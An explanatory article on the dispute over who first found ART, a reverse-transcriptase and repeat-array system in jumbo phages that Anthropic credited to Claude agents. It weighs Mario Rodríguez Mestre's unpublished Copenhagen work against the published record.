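# What Mario Rodríguez Mestre's group knew about the ART phage enzymes before Anthropic's announcement

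## What are the ART enzymes, and what did Anthropic announce?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that Claude had discovered ART, an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he had been working on the same system for four years and that his team had given Claude important findings during that work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reported that Anthropic denies learning anything from his conversations with Claude.

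ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases, is Anthropic's name for three neighbouring parts of the virus's DNA: the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a second gene of unknown function, and a row of repeated DNA units. Priority, the credit for being first to make a discovery, depends on who knew about which of these parts and when.

### Phages, reverse transcriptases and repeats

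A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It puts its DNA into a bacterium and makes the cell produce new phages. Most phages have genomes tens of thousands of DNA letters long. Biologists call a phage "jumbo" if its genome has more than 200,000 letters, which is enough for hundreds of genes, many of them unstudied.

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, a related molecule, and then use the RNA to make proteins. A reverse transcriptase does the reverse of the first step, copying RNA into DNA. HIV depends on one, laboratories use them routinely, and some newer genome-engineering tools contain one. Bacteria have many families of reverse transcriptases and often use them to defend against phages. The one in ART is found mainly in the phages themselves, so we can infer only roughly what it does from the better-known bacterial enzymes.

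Non-coding RNA does a job in the cell itself instead of encoding a protein, and several bacterial reverse transcriptases depend on one. In *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, Tang, Žedaveinytė and Burman worked out the structure of DRT9, a bacterial defence system. A single non-coding RNA is both the scaffold around which DRT9's six-part complex assembles and the template from which the enzyme makes strands of DNA made up only of the letter A.

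Biologists pay close attention to rows of repeats in DNA because of CRISPR. Many bacteria keep in their own DNA a row of short repeats separated by pieces of viral DNA, each left over from a past infection. The cell copies the row into RNA and cuts the RNA into short pieces called guides. In the best-known version, a guide leads a protein to any DNA that matches the viral piece, and the protein cuts it. The genes for such proteins, the cas genes, usually lie close to the row of repeats. Because a new guide sends the protein to a new target, CRISPR became a gene-editing tool, for which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers first noticed CRISPR only as an unusual repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria, which Anthropic mentions near the top of its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

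A more recent precedent is TIGR, a different family of arrays that Faure, Saito and colleagues, including the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang of MIT, found in phages and parasitic bacteria. These arrays produce RNAs 36 letters long that guide a partner protein to particular DNA sequences. Some of the partner proteins include a part that cuts DNA. An array beside an unfamiliar gene is therefore a reasonable lead, but genomes contain many repeats, and most of them don't guide anything.

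### The three parts of ART

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase. Studies of a jumbo phage had identified it before September 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged this.

The partner gene, whose function is unknown, lies next to the enzyme's gene. Bacteria and similar microbes often produce a reverse transcriptase together with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs from the same stretch of DNA, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues that Anthropic put on its site with the announcement.

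The array is the unusual part. Yoon and colleagues found that each unit is about 200 letters long. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), citing the same document, reports that an array holds between 3 and 21 units, which makes the whole array roughly 600 to 4,200 letters long. The units resemble one another but are not interchangeable, because they produce distinct RNAs. ART therefore seems to have a set of non-coding RNAs, whereas DRT9 has only one.

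None of the arrays has cas genes nearby, so ART is not a type of CRISPR that earlier surveys missed. It resembles CRISPR only in layout, with evenly spaced repeats that sit next to a gene for an enzyme that handles DNA or RNA and produce a set of different RNAs. A 200-letter ART unit is more than five times as long as a TIGR guide and much longer than a typical CRISPR guide.

Yoon and colleagues interpret the arrangement as a sign that "a repertoire of distinct RNAs" directs the reverse transcriptase. The RNAs might be templates that the enzyme copies into DNA, as in DRT9, or guides that take the enzyme or its partner to a target, as in CRISPR. The published evidence does not show which of these, if either, is correct.

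### What Anthropic claimed as new

Anthropic described the finding in several places on the same day, with claims of varying strength. On X, it described "a previously unknown enzyme system hidden in the DNA of bacteriophages". In its web announcement, it said Claude had "autonomously" discovered a novel enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". In the abstract of the technical report, Yoon and colleagues called ART "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs" (reverse transcriptases). Reuters made a weaker claim, that Claude had "helped discover" the system, in a story Deccan Chronicle published as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

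The company's most careful claim of novelty was narrower than any of these. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the company said that earlier studies of a jumbo phage had identified the underlying reverse transcriptase, and that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeat array and the additional protein as parts of a potentially distinct system. The headline omits the hedges "appeared" and "potentially".

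When Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme had already been identified, no one in Copenhagen had yet contested the matter in public. Deccan Chronicle carried Reuters' mention of the already identified enzyme on 24 September, the day after the announcement, and Mestre's objection did not reach the press until 27 September.

The phrase "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs" is the hardest to reconcile with the concession because, read literally, it means the enzymes themselves are new. The two could both be true if earlier researchers had seen an enzyme of this kind in one phage but nobody had grouped it with its relatives as a family. The phrase would then be a claim about classification rather than a claim to have found an enzyme nobody had seen.

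Anthropic claims to have noticed that the enzyme, the partner gene and the array belong together. Claude did not find new DNA, since every sequence it read was already in a database. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* likewise describes what the agents flagged as an uncatalogued pattern around a known enzyme.

Some biologists thought that was too little to call a discovery. One argued in a widely shared post, later endorsed by the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Anthropic's CRISPR example partly answers this, because there too researchers found the odd repeat before they knew its function. But that example was picked in hindsight, and people don't retell the history of repeats that turned out to do nothing.

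The agent that reported ART searched the scientific literature before it filed its report, but that search would not have found unpublished work in Copenhagen or anywhere else. The narrow claim, "first to recognise", could therefore at best mean first as far as the public record showed.

### How the search ran

Anthropic formed its biology research group in the spring of 2026 and built it a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. ART was the first result from the group and its laboratory. The group wanted to know whether a general AI model could take over a slow part of genome mining, which means searching sequence databases for useful molecules.

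Yoon and colleagues write in their introduction that many of the largest databases hold DNA extracted straight from the environment, without growing the organisms it came from, and that these databases double in size about every four years. They say conventional software can search them only for features specified in advance. Unusual features that nobody specified go unnoticed unless an expert happens to look, and there are too few experts to examine billions of sequences.

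In a single research brief, the team asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, which are groups of proteins with similar sequences. Agents did the work. These are copies of a model, in this case Claude Mythos 5, that carry out a task in many steps and can run software. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. According to the totals Constantin gave from the report, the run took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours and used 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. There was no human input during the run.

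The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. They then scored 3,564 families of candidate partner genes, on the reasoning that a gene repeatedly found beside a reverse transcriptase probably works with it, and filed 19 reports for people to read. News stories rounded the figures to 950 agents, 21 hours, 3,500 candidate systems and 20 finalists, and several reported the clusters as individual enzymes. These differences matter little to the dispute.

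One agent found the array while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, not through the scoring of partner genes. Constantin described this as a side path. The agent noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye", and only then counted the units, compared them with systems already described and searched the literature. For a language model, "by eye" can only mean that it picked out the pattern as it read the letters.

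Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts support this. They also traced the behaviour to particular internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is evidence about how the agent noticed the array, but not about how much people had steered the search beforehand or what the model might already have learned in training.

Claude's part ended with the computer work. Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

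### What the RNA evidence shows

A row of repeats in a genome could be inert, so the first thing to check was whether the phage copies the array into RNA. In *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) credited Anthropic's own team with confirming in the laboratory that the array is active and produces a set of different short RNAs. Yoon and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the arrays "are highly expressed and appear as discrete units during Staphylococcus phage infection", but did not separate their own experiments from other people's data.

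According to Constantin, Anthropic's laboratory tests showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. The figure that drew the most attention, that the array's RNA makes up as much as 8% of all phage RNA 15 minutes into an infection, came from published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This is consistent with The Express Tribune's report that the laboratory works only at the two lowest biosafety levels and does not handle microbes that can infect people, which several kinds of *Staphylococcus* can do.

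Eight per cent is a lot for such a short stretch of DNA, since even an array of 21 units would take up only about 2% of a genome that just qualifies as jumbo. A phage that makes so much of its early RNA from one small region probably benefits from doing so. But the 8% figure is a maximum from one phage at one moment, and we can't tell from it what the RNAs are for.

Other scientists had already produced the infection data, so Anthropic's hypothesis cannot have influenced the measurements. If anything, this makes the data stronger evidence. It also means that RNA from an ART array was in public data before September 2026.

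Constantin noted that, by the report's own account, the team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on the RNAs from the array. The central idea, that a set of RNAs directs the enzyme, therefore rests for now on the three parts being neighbours. Neighbouring genes in phages often work together, so the idea is plausible, but an experiment in which the purified enzyme copied one of these RNAs into DNA would be much stronger evidence.

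Anthropic said that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This argument rests on resemblance to a small number of systems. The company did not claim that ART can edit genes, and it did not claim to know what ART does for the phage. 张 reported that the researchers thought ART worth pursuing as a possible RNA-guided system, but that the resemblance did not establish that it can edit genes. Anthropic's next questions are what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the phage controls the system. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that any use in biology remained unclear, but called the work a major advancement because the AI had done it mostly on its own.

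News reports quoted Feng Zhang's assessment more than any other. He had read the technical report for Anthropic, and he called the connection between reverse transcriptases and arrays of RNA repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation, according to The Express Tribune. He reportedly added that it was an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. Zhang helped find the TIGR arrays, so he is well placed to judge whether an array deserves attention. But he was commenting on how interesting ART is, not on whether Claude was the first to see it, and reading a manuscript at a company's request is not journal peer review.

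### The later versions

Anthropic published the technical report on its own site on 23 September. A version appeared in October on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. The figures and quotations above come from the September version.

Anthropic also changed the web announcement after publication. It edited the page on 7 October, by which time the spelling of "hotspring" in a passage about Yellowstone had been corrected. It later moved the page from the news section of its site to the research section, and last modified it there on 28 October. The headline and opening summary stayed the same. They still described ART as a novel enzyme system that Claude had discovered with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists, and did not mention Copenhagen. By 28 October, Mestre's objection had been in print for a month, in The New York Times and in reprints such as The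 Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

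## What do Mestre and his colleagues say they found, and when?

Mestre says he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and that his group knew about the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had published none of this. He gave his account in interviews that ran in The New York Times on 27 September 2026, the Spanish news site elDiario.es on 30 September and CNN on 8 October.

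The reports of these interviews don't all give the same date for the same finding. This matters because Anthropic claims to have been first to find the system, not the enzyme. Evidence that Mestre's group found the enzyme earlier therefore wouldn't contradict the company, but evidence that they found the array earlier might.

### Mestre's background

Mestre is a Spanish computational biologist. On his profile on the social network Bluesky, he describes himself as "PhDoing at University of Copenhagen" and lists CRISPR and bacterial defence systems among his interests. He also writes "RT=Reverse Transcriptase", a joke on the usual abbreviation for reposting.

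Between November 2024 and October 2025 he reposted news of two studies and a tool that searches for proteins partly by the genes around them. One study looked at retrons (bacterial defence systems built around a reverse transcriptase) in soil and water. The other traced telomerase, which maintains the ends of our chromosomes, to antiviral reverse transcriptases in bacteria. He was clearly following this field before Anthropic had a biology group, but none of these posts is about the jumbo-phage enzymes, so they don't help to date his finding.

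### What he told each interviewer

In an interview with Carl Zimmer for The New York Times, Mestre said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). He said he had first encountered the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and that the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He also said "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago."

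The enzymes' nickname, "jumbotron", presumably comes from the jumbo phages that carry them. Anthropic's name, array-associated reverse transcriptases, refers to the array of repeats. A 2022 file that used the word "jumbotron" would therefore support Mestre's date for the enzyme, but it would not show that anyone had noticed the repeats.

Other outlets retold the Times interview in broader terms. Anadolu Ajansı reported that the team had spent four years on the enzyme system and "related molecules", but did not name them. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reported that the team had already discovered "this particular pattern", meaning the repeats around the known enzyme, but gave no date. The remark about the repeats is the only dated statement in Mestre's own words in these retellings.

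The boldest version of the claim appeared three days later in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (Martínez Ron, 2026). In the summary under its headline, the newspaper paraphrases Mestre as maintaining that he described the molecular system in 2022. In Argentina, Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) similarly reports that researchers say they have studied "those same structures" since 2022.

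By the time of his CNN interview, published in Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre was directly comparing his work with Anthropic's. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN his unpublished work describes the same viral signatures as Anthropic's. He said that this was more than two groups studying similar proteins: "It is essentially the same finding."

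The interviews in Bot Mutiny, Anadolu Ajansı and Recul are all with Mestre. He says "we", but none of them quotes a colleague who confirms his dates. He also has an obvious interest in the outcome, since the work forms part of his doctorate. But he told CNN that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't demonstrate that it had. Someone inventing an earlier discovery would also probably have claimed more for the repeats than "more than one year ago".

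### Do the dates fit together?

Mestre's remark to the Times implies that his group knew about the repeats by September 2025. If he is right, that was roughly half a year or more before Anthropic formed its biology research group in the spring of 2026. It is unclear from the remark how much earlier the group knew, and up to three years could have passed between when it first saw the enzyme and when it first saw the array.

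The simplest reading is that the group found the enzyme in 2022 and noticed the repeats later, perhaps as late as the summer of 2025. The group may instead have seen both in 2022, which would make "more than one year ago" an understatement. This seems less likely, because a scientist who had known about the repeats for four years would have good reason to say so in a dispute over who saw them first. But the quotation is short, and he may have been answering a narrower question, such as whether the group knew of the repeats early enough for a current model to have trained on them.

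The elDiario.es version is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. Biologists who say someone "described" a system normally mean that the person published an account of it, which Mestre's group had not done. The word could refer to a private write-up, or the newspaper may have given the enzyme's date as the date for the whole system. If Mestre did write an account of the enzyme, partner gene and array in 2022, he should have a document from that year, which would be much stronger evidence than any of the interviews.

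Perfil's wording doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers can study an enzyme for years without noticing the array next to it, even though the genome they downloaded contains both. According to Anthropic, this happened in the earlier jumbo-phage studies.

Bot Mutiny reports both the 2022 date and the remark about the repeats but doesn't connect them. Neither Anadolu Ajansı nor Recul gives a separate date for the repeats. None of the three sources gives a date for the partner gene or reports that the group had studied the RNAs.

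| Part of ART | What the group says it knew | Earliest date claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | It occurs in jumbo phages; the group called the enzymes "jumbotrons" | 2022 | Bot Mutiny, from the Times |
| Repeat array | The group was "aware of these repeats" | September 2025 or earlier | Bot Mutiny, from the Times |
| | Mestre described the "system", which may or may not include the array | 2022 | Martínez Ron |
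| Partner gene | Nothing specific; "essentially the same finding" would include it | No separate date | Recul, from CNN |
| Associated RNAs | Nothing specific; "related molecules" might include them | No separate date; about 2022 if included | Anadolu Ajansı, from the Times |
| Function | No reported claim to know it | None | None |

The blank for the partner gene is probably less serious than it looks, because a group that had noticed the repeats had very likely seen the partner gene too, though it may not have thought the gene mattered. Standard software automatically marks the genes in a newly sequenced genome, so a researcher who looks up one gene usually sees its neighbours straight away. A row of repeats outside any gene is easier to miss.

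A DNA sequence alone does not show that a phage copies its repeats into RNA, so to know about the RNAs, Mestre's group would have needed its own experiment or someone else's measurements. The public *Staphylococcus* phage data that Anthropic used would have been enough, and a computational group could have analysed them without a laboratory. It is not known whether Mestre's group did so.

### What "essentially the same finding" would require

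Mestre's comparison holds only if the jumbotrons are the same enzymes as those in ART. Both are reverse transcriptases from jumbo phages, but that doesn't settle the question, because one kind of phage could carry several kinds of reverse transcriptase. Biologists would test this by comparing the protein sequences and checking whether the two sets fall on the same branch of the enzymes' family tree.

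To match Anthropic's report, the group's files would also need to show the same partner gene beside the enzyme and the same kind of array, with repeats of similar length and sequence. Mestre's phrase "these repeats" implies that he recognised the repeats in Anthropic's report as ones he already knew. He is in a good position to judge because he can compare the report with his own files, while outsiders have only the report.

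It is hardest to establish whether the group had understood that the enzyme, partner gene and array belong together. If an old file contained the note "odd repeats next to the reverse transcriptase" for a single phage, it would show that someone in Copenhagen had seen the array before Claude did, but the note could have been a passing remark. A table listing all three parts in phage after phage would be much closer to what Anthropic says Claude recognised.

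The combination is rare, so a description that includes all of it is unlikely to refer to something else, which helps Mestre. If his files describe only the enzyme, the match would be weak evidence.

Even if the two groups' work matches in the DNA, Anthropic would have added something to the finding if the Copenhagen group had no RNA data and had not thought of the RNAs as directing the enzyme. The word "essentially" allows for that difference. Mestre doesn't need to have worked out what the system does, because Anthropic hasn't either.

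### The unpublished record

Recul reports that Mestre told CNN he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Times, reports that the group often used Anthropic's models for help with coding and manuscript drafts, and shared unpublished information with Claude. Whether the group had the finding is a separate question from what that sharing could have led to.

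The analyses are the most relevant of these materials because Recul ties them directly to the disputed systems. The manuscripts may be unrelated, since a research group usually has several papers in progress and Bot Mutiny doesn't say that any of the drafts concerned the jumbotrons. Recul doesn't say which chapters of the dissertation discuss the jumbotrons, or when Mestre wrote those chapters.

It is also unclear how far the dissertation has got. Mestre's Bluesky profile, which shows a repost from October 2025, still describes him as "PhDoing", and Recul says he used Claude while completing his doctorate. Recul doesn't say whether he has defended the thesis or whether the university holds a copy, open or embargoed. A thesis submitted before 23 September 2026 would be valuable evidence, because the university would have recorded the date and the examiners would have read the text. A conference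 poster, recorded talk or deposited dataset could serve the same purpose, but neither Recul nor Bot Mutiny mentions one.

Neither outlet explains why the group hadn't published. The group may have seen the repeats as only the start of a project and been waiting for experiments to show what the enzymes do. This is a guess, and Mestre may have had other reasons, such as saving the result for his thesis.

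He may be able to prove his dates with conversations in his Claude account. These should be dated, so one from before September 2025 that mentioned the repeats would confirm what he told the Times. It would be stronger evidence than a file on his own computer, because he could have changed the file's date, whereas Anthropic may still have a copy of the conversation. Emails to colleagues and the change history of the group's code could also help.

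Recul wrote on 16 October that outsiders could not yet compare Anthropic's evidence with Mestre's. Anthropic's preprint had been on bioRxiv since 11 October, but Mestre's work was still unpublished.

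## What had Mestre and his colleagues published before the announcement?

Mestre had been publishing on bacterial reverse transcriptases since 2020. His two main papers are surveys that classify these enzymes, partly by the genes and non-coding RNAs next to them. ART combines the same elements in an unusual way, so he was well prepared to notice it. But judging by their titles and abstracts, none of his papers describes ART.

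### Retrons

His first survey covered retrons, bacterial systems that make short, single-stranded DNA. In 1984 researchers noticed that some bacteria make a lot of this DNA, all of one length. Five years later they traced it to a reverse transcriptase, the first found in bacteria. Over the next thirty years they saw 16 natural retrons make such DNA, according to *An experimental census of retrons for DNA production and genome editing*, but found no conclusive evidence of what it did for the cell.

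A retron makes its DNA from a short non-coding RNA that folds into a particular shape. The retron's reverse transcriptase, encoded next to the RNA, recognises this shape and copies part of the RNA into DNA. The cell makes many copies of the RNA, so one small stretch of its genome can produce hundreds of pieces of DNA.

In August 2020, Gao, Altae-Tran and colleagues in Feng Zhang's laboratory reported in *Diverse Enzymatic Activities Mediate Antiviral Immunity in Prokaryotes* that four retrons protected the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* from phages. The protection disappeared when the researchers disabled the reverse transcriptase or altered the DNA it made. It also depended on proteins, or parts of proteins, that accompany the enzyme.

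Biologists now generally think that the retron's DNA works as an alarm. When a phage directly or indirectly damages or alters the DNA, the change releases a toxic partner protein. The infected cell dies, which spares the rest of the population.

Mestre, González-Delgado and colleagues followed in December 2020 with *Systematic prediction of genes functionally associated with bacterial retrons*. They aimed to predict which other genes work with retrons in general. According to *Landscape of retron diversity across the SPIRE microbial metagenome resource*, they used 1,928 reference sequences and three kinds of evidence: the family tree of the enzymes, the structure of the RNAs and the accompanying proteins.

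Software builds a family tree by lining up the protein sequences and putting the most similar ones on the same branch, because they probably share a recent ancestor. Researchers then look at the genes on either side of each enzyme's gene. Bacterial genomes rearrange a good deal as they evolve, so a gene that stays next to the enzyme's gene in many different bacteria probably works with the enzyme. The RNAs are harder to find because their genes lack the start and stop signals that mark a gene for a protein. Researchers usually look near the enzyme's gene for DNA whose RNA would fold into a similar shape in related bacteria.

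Mestre and his co-authors found that retrons generally have three parts: a non-coding RNA, a reverse transcriptase and an additional protein, which in some retrons is fused to the reverse transcriptase. They divided retrons into 13 types based on the additional protein, whose function varies widely. Other researchers still use these types as their starting point.

Like a retron, ART has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and non-coding RNA. The main difference is that a retron's enzyme copies a single kind of RNA, whereas the ART array produces several. Anyone who had worked on the 2020 classification would have known to check the neighbouring genes and nearby RNA of an unfamiliar reverse transcriptase.

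### Defence-associated reverse transcriptases

Bacteria also have reverse transcriptases that belong neither to retrons nor to mobile DNA, which copies itself from place to place. Specialists had put many of these into "unknown groups", or UGs. Gao and colleagues found a function for several of them in the same 2020 paper.

They looked for new defence genes near known ones, because bacterial defence genes tend to cluster together. They started with every genome of bacteria and archaea (a separate branch of single-celled life) in the public database GenBank in November 2018, which together encode 620 million proteins. The team collected about 8.7 million genes that lay within ten genes or 10,000 DNA letters of a known defence system, and grouped them by similarity into about 600,000 clusters. It kept clusters whose members often appeared near defence genes and in varied surroundings, which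 left 7,472 candidates. It then put 48 candidate systems into *E. coli* and exposed the bacteria to phages, and 29 of the systems gave protection.

Reverse transcriptases from six of the unknown groups were among those that gave protection. When the team altered the part of each enzyme that does the copying, the protection disappeared. Gao and colleagues named them defence-associated reverse transcriptases, or DRTs. Two of the six work only together, and they also need a non-coding RNA made from the same stretch of DNA.

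The Abi enzymes are close relatives of the UGs. They are named after abortive infection, in which an infected cell shuts down or dies before the phage can spread. Mestre, Gao and colleagues surveyed the two sets together in *UG/Abi* (2022), published in Nucleic Acids Research. They raised the number of known groups to 42. Two years earlier, Gao and colleagues had referred to 16 unknown groups, although part of the increase may come from including the Abi enzymes. They predicted that in most of the 42 groups, the enzyme works with other genes or with extra parts built into the enzyme itself.

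Researchers divide the groups into three classes by their position on the family tree and the protein parts that go with them. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, a preprint that Mestre shared on Bluesky in October 2025, uses this division. Its Class 1 includes three Abi enzymes, the first in the collection that anyone studied in experiments. According to *Semirandom DNA adducts regulate a filamentous defense-associated reverse transcriptase*, enzymes in this class join together and build DNA without copying a template. The DNA stays attached to the protein, and its sequence looks random.

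Class 2 is closer to ART. Its members have a reverse transcriptase, a non-coding RNA and sometimes an additional protein. One of them, DRT2, has an RNA about 280 letters long. During a phage infection, the enzyme repeatedly copies this RNA into DNA, and the row of repeats forms a gene for a toxic protein. Class 2 also includes DRT9, which makes DNA consisting only of the letter A.

Biologists had already linked reverse transcriptases with repeats, but those repeats were different from ART's. DRT2 makes its repeats during an infection, from a single RNA, whereas ART's repeats are already in the phage's genome and produce several different RNAs. The word "repeats" in any private file that Mestre might produce would therefore not be enough to identify ART, because notes that mention it next to "reverse transcriptase" could be about DRT2 or a similar system.

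Non-coding RNA is also uncommon in this part of the family. *Non-coding RNA mediates the defense-associated reverse transcriptase (DRT) anti-phage oligomerization transition* cites the 2022 survey as showing that most UG and Abi systems have none, and names DRT2, DRT3 and DRT9 as exceptions. An enzyme beside an array that makes a set of RNAs would have looked odd to anyone who knew the survey well.

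Most UG systems still have no known function, according to *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA*, so someone with Mestre's background would have had many unexplained enzymes to choose from. This may partly explain why the jumbotrons stayed unpublished for four years, though he hasn't said so in the published interviews.

### The Copenhagen group and the co-authors

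Mestre did his early work with a group in Granada that studies soil bacteria. Two of its members, Nicolás Toro and Francisco Martínez-Abarca, co-wrote both surveys. They also wrote a review with him, *Prokaryotic reverse transcriptases* (Gonzalez-Delgado, Rodriguez Mestre and colleagues, 2021), on how bacteria turned enzymes that originally served mobile DNA into defence systems. By then Mestre seems to have been at the Alberto Sols biomedical research institute in Madrid.

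The 2022 survey had a wider group of authors, ten in all. Linyi Gao, who had led the 2020 experiments in Zhang's laboratory, was the second author, and Zhang was the ninth. The third, Shiraz Shah, had already published with Rafael Pinilla-Redondo, who now runs a laboratory at the University of Copenhagen.

Pinilla-Redondo's laboratory is the most likely source of the jumbotron work. Its web page, the University of Copenhagen's *Phage Biology & Bacterial Immunity*, lists three papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mestre co-wrote. But the page doesn't list him as a member of the laboratory, and the only doctoral fellow it lists is someone else. He may belong to another group in the same department, or the list may be incomplete. On his Bluesky profile, Mestre tags microUCPH, which appears to belong to the university's microbiologists but doesn't show which group he is in.

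Knowing which group did the work would help, because Pinilla-Redondo's laboratory does experiments as well as computing. If the work took place there, the group could have infected bacteria with a jumbo phage and measured the RNAs itself, though there is no public sign that it did. Knowing who the colleagues are would also help, since any of them could confirm or correct the dates Mestre has given.

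The three Copenhagen papers are about other subjects. One, from 2024, is about a type of CRISPR that plasmids (small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria) use against one another. Another, published in Science in 2025, is about chemically modified molecules that carry alarm signals inside bacteria. The third, which went online in October 2024, reviews non-coding RNAs in bacterial immunity.

The review is the closest of the three to ART in subject. If Mestre's account is right, his group knew of the repeats by September 2025 at the latest, about a year after the review appeared. Reviews mostly summarise published work, and a group saving a new system for its own paper would have had good reason to leave it out. So if the review doesn't mention the array, we can infer almost nothing from that about what the group knew at the time.

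### Do any of the papers describe ART?

The retron survey is unlikely to include ART's enzyme, because it covered only one branch of reverse transcriptases. The enzyme would belong there only if it were a kind of retron, and Yoon and colleagues presented ART as a new family. The survey's abstract describes 13 types of retron and does not mention jumbo phages or a row of 200-letter repeats.

*UG/Abi* is a better candidate because it covers enzymes whose function nobody knew. Its abstract doesn't mention jumbo phages or repeat arrays either, but such a survey rests on long lists of sequences, usually in supplementary files, and an enzyme from a jumbo phage could be listed there without comment. To find out, someone would have to compare the protein sequence of ART's enzyme with those in the survey. Mestre and colleagues published the paper under an open licence, so this wouldn't require his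 private files or Anthropic's help.

If the enzyme appeared in the list, Anthropic's narrow claim would still hold, but the phrase "a novel family" would be harder to defend, especially if the survey had put the enzyme and its relatives in their own group. If the list also included the partner gene, two of ART's three parts would have been published together since 2022.

The survey was less likely to pick up the array than any other part. It mainly looked for genes and protein parts that accompany the enzymes, and that method would miss a row of repeats that doesn't encode a protein. The 2022 authors did consider non-coding RNAs, so they could have come across the array, but only by looking at the DNA beside that particular enzyme. Scoring partner genes did not reveal the array in Anthropic's search either.

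The date of *UG/Abi* may also explain why Martínez Ron reported that Mestre had "described" the system in 2022. The newspaper may have confused a published paper on related enzymes with private work on this system. Mestre may also have first seen the jumbo-phage enzymes while working on the survey, which would fit the date he gave The New York Times. Both explanations are guesses.

Mestre's own statements are the best evidence that the survey doesn't describe the whole system. He told CNN that his work on it was unpublished, and he talked about drafts in a private Claude account. If he had described the enzyme, partner gene and array in a journal in 2022, he could have pointed to that paper instead. He may have forgotten what was in his supplementary tables, but he is unlikely to have forgotten publishing a discovery he was now fighting over.

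### What the September report takes from this field

Yoon and colleagues built on the same ideas as Mestre's surveys. They cite two references for their remark that bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs. One may well be the 2020 retron paper, since its main finding is close to that remark. Mestre had also published the type of conventional survey that they hope Claude can improve on, in which software sorts the enzymes and an expert looks over the results.

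A citation of Mestre would show that Anthropic's scientists knew his published papers, as one would expect of people who write about bacterial reverse transcriptases, but not that they knew about the jumbotrons. The lack of a citation would not be suspicious either, because they could have cited other reviews and surveys for the same points.

### What his expertise is worth as evidence

Mestre's record makes his account more believable. He had the methods and data to find an unusual reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage, and by 2022 he had spent at least two years on the enzyme family. He is also unlikely to have confused ART with another system when he told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same.

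But Mestre's publications don't establish when he first noticed the array. He would have had almost the same list of papers in September 2026 whether he noticed it in 2022, in 2025, or on the day he read Anthropic's announcement. The papers show that he could have found ART, but his priority claim depends on whether he had found it before the announcement.

*UG/Abi* had ten authors, and several of them had worked on these enzymes for at least as long as Mestre, but only he has publicly said that he knew about ART's repeats before the announcement. Some of the others may be among the colleagues he refers to. Zhang seems to have first learned of the link between reverse transcriptases and arrays of RNA repeats when he read the September report for Anthropic, since he called the link intriguing. His reaction is weak evidence that the link was not a prominent result of the 2022 survey, because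 a co-author would probably have recognised it. It isn't evidence against Mestre's account of what he found later, since Zhang would have had no particular reason to know about unpublished work in Copenhagen.

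## What had other researchers already seen or published?

Anthropic conceded from the start that other scientists had already identified ART's reverse transcriptase. A specialist in San Francisco has since said that many people in the field know about such systems. But none of the critics quoted by Recul and Bot Mutiny names a paper that describes the enzyme, the partner gene and the array together.

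### Earlier studies of the enzyme

*An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that previous studies had "identified" the enzyme. The statement doesn't name the studies or give an earlier name for the enzyme. Recul and Bot Mutiny repeat the concession without adding either detail.

"Identified" could mean that someone purified the enzyme and tested it, or only that software labelled its gene. Labelling seems more likely, because Anthropic's own team had not shown that the enzyme is active and would have had good reason to mention an earlier group that had.

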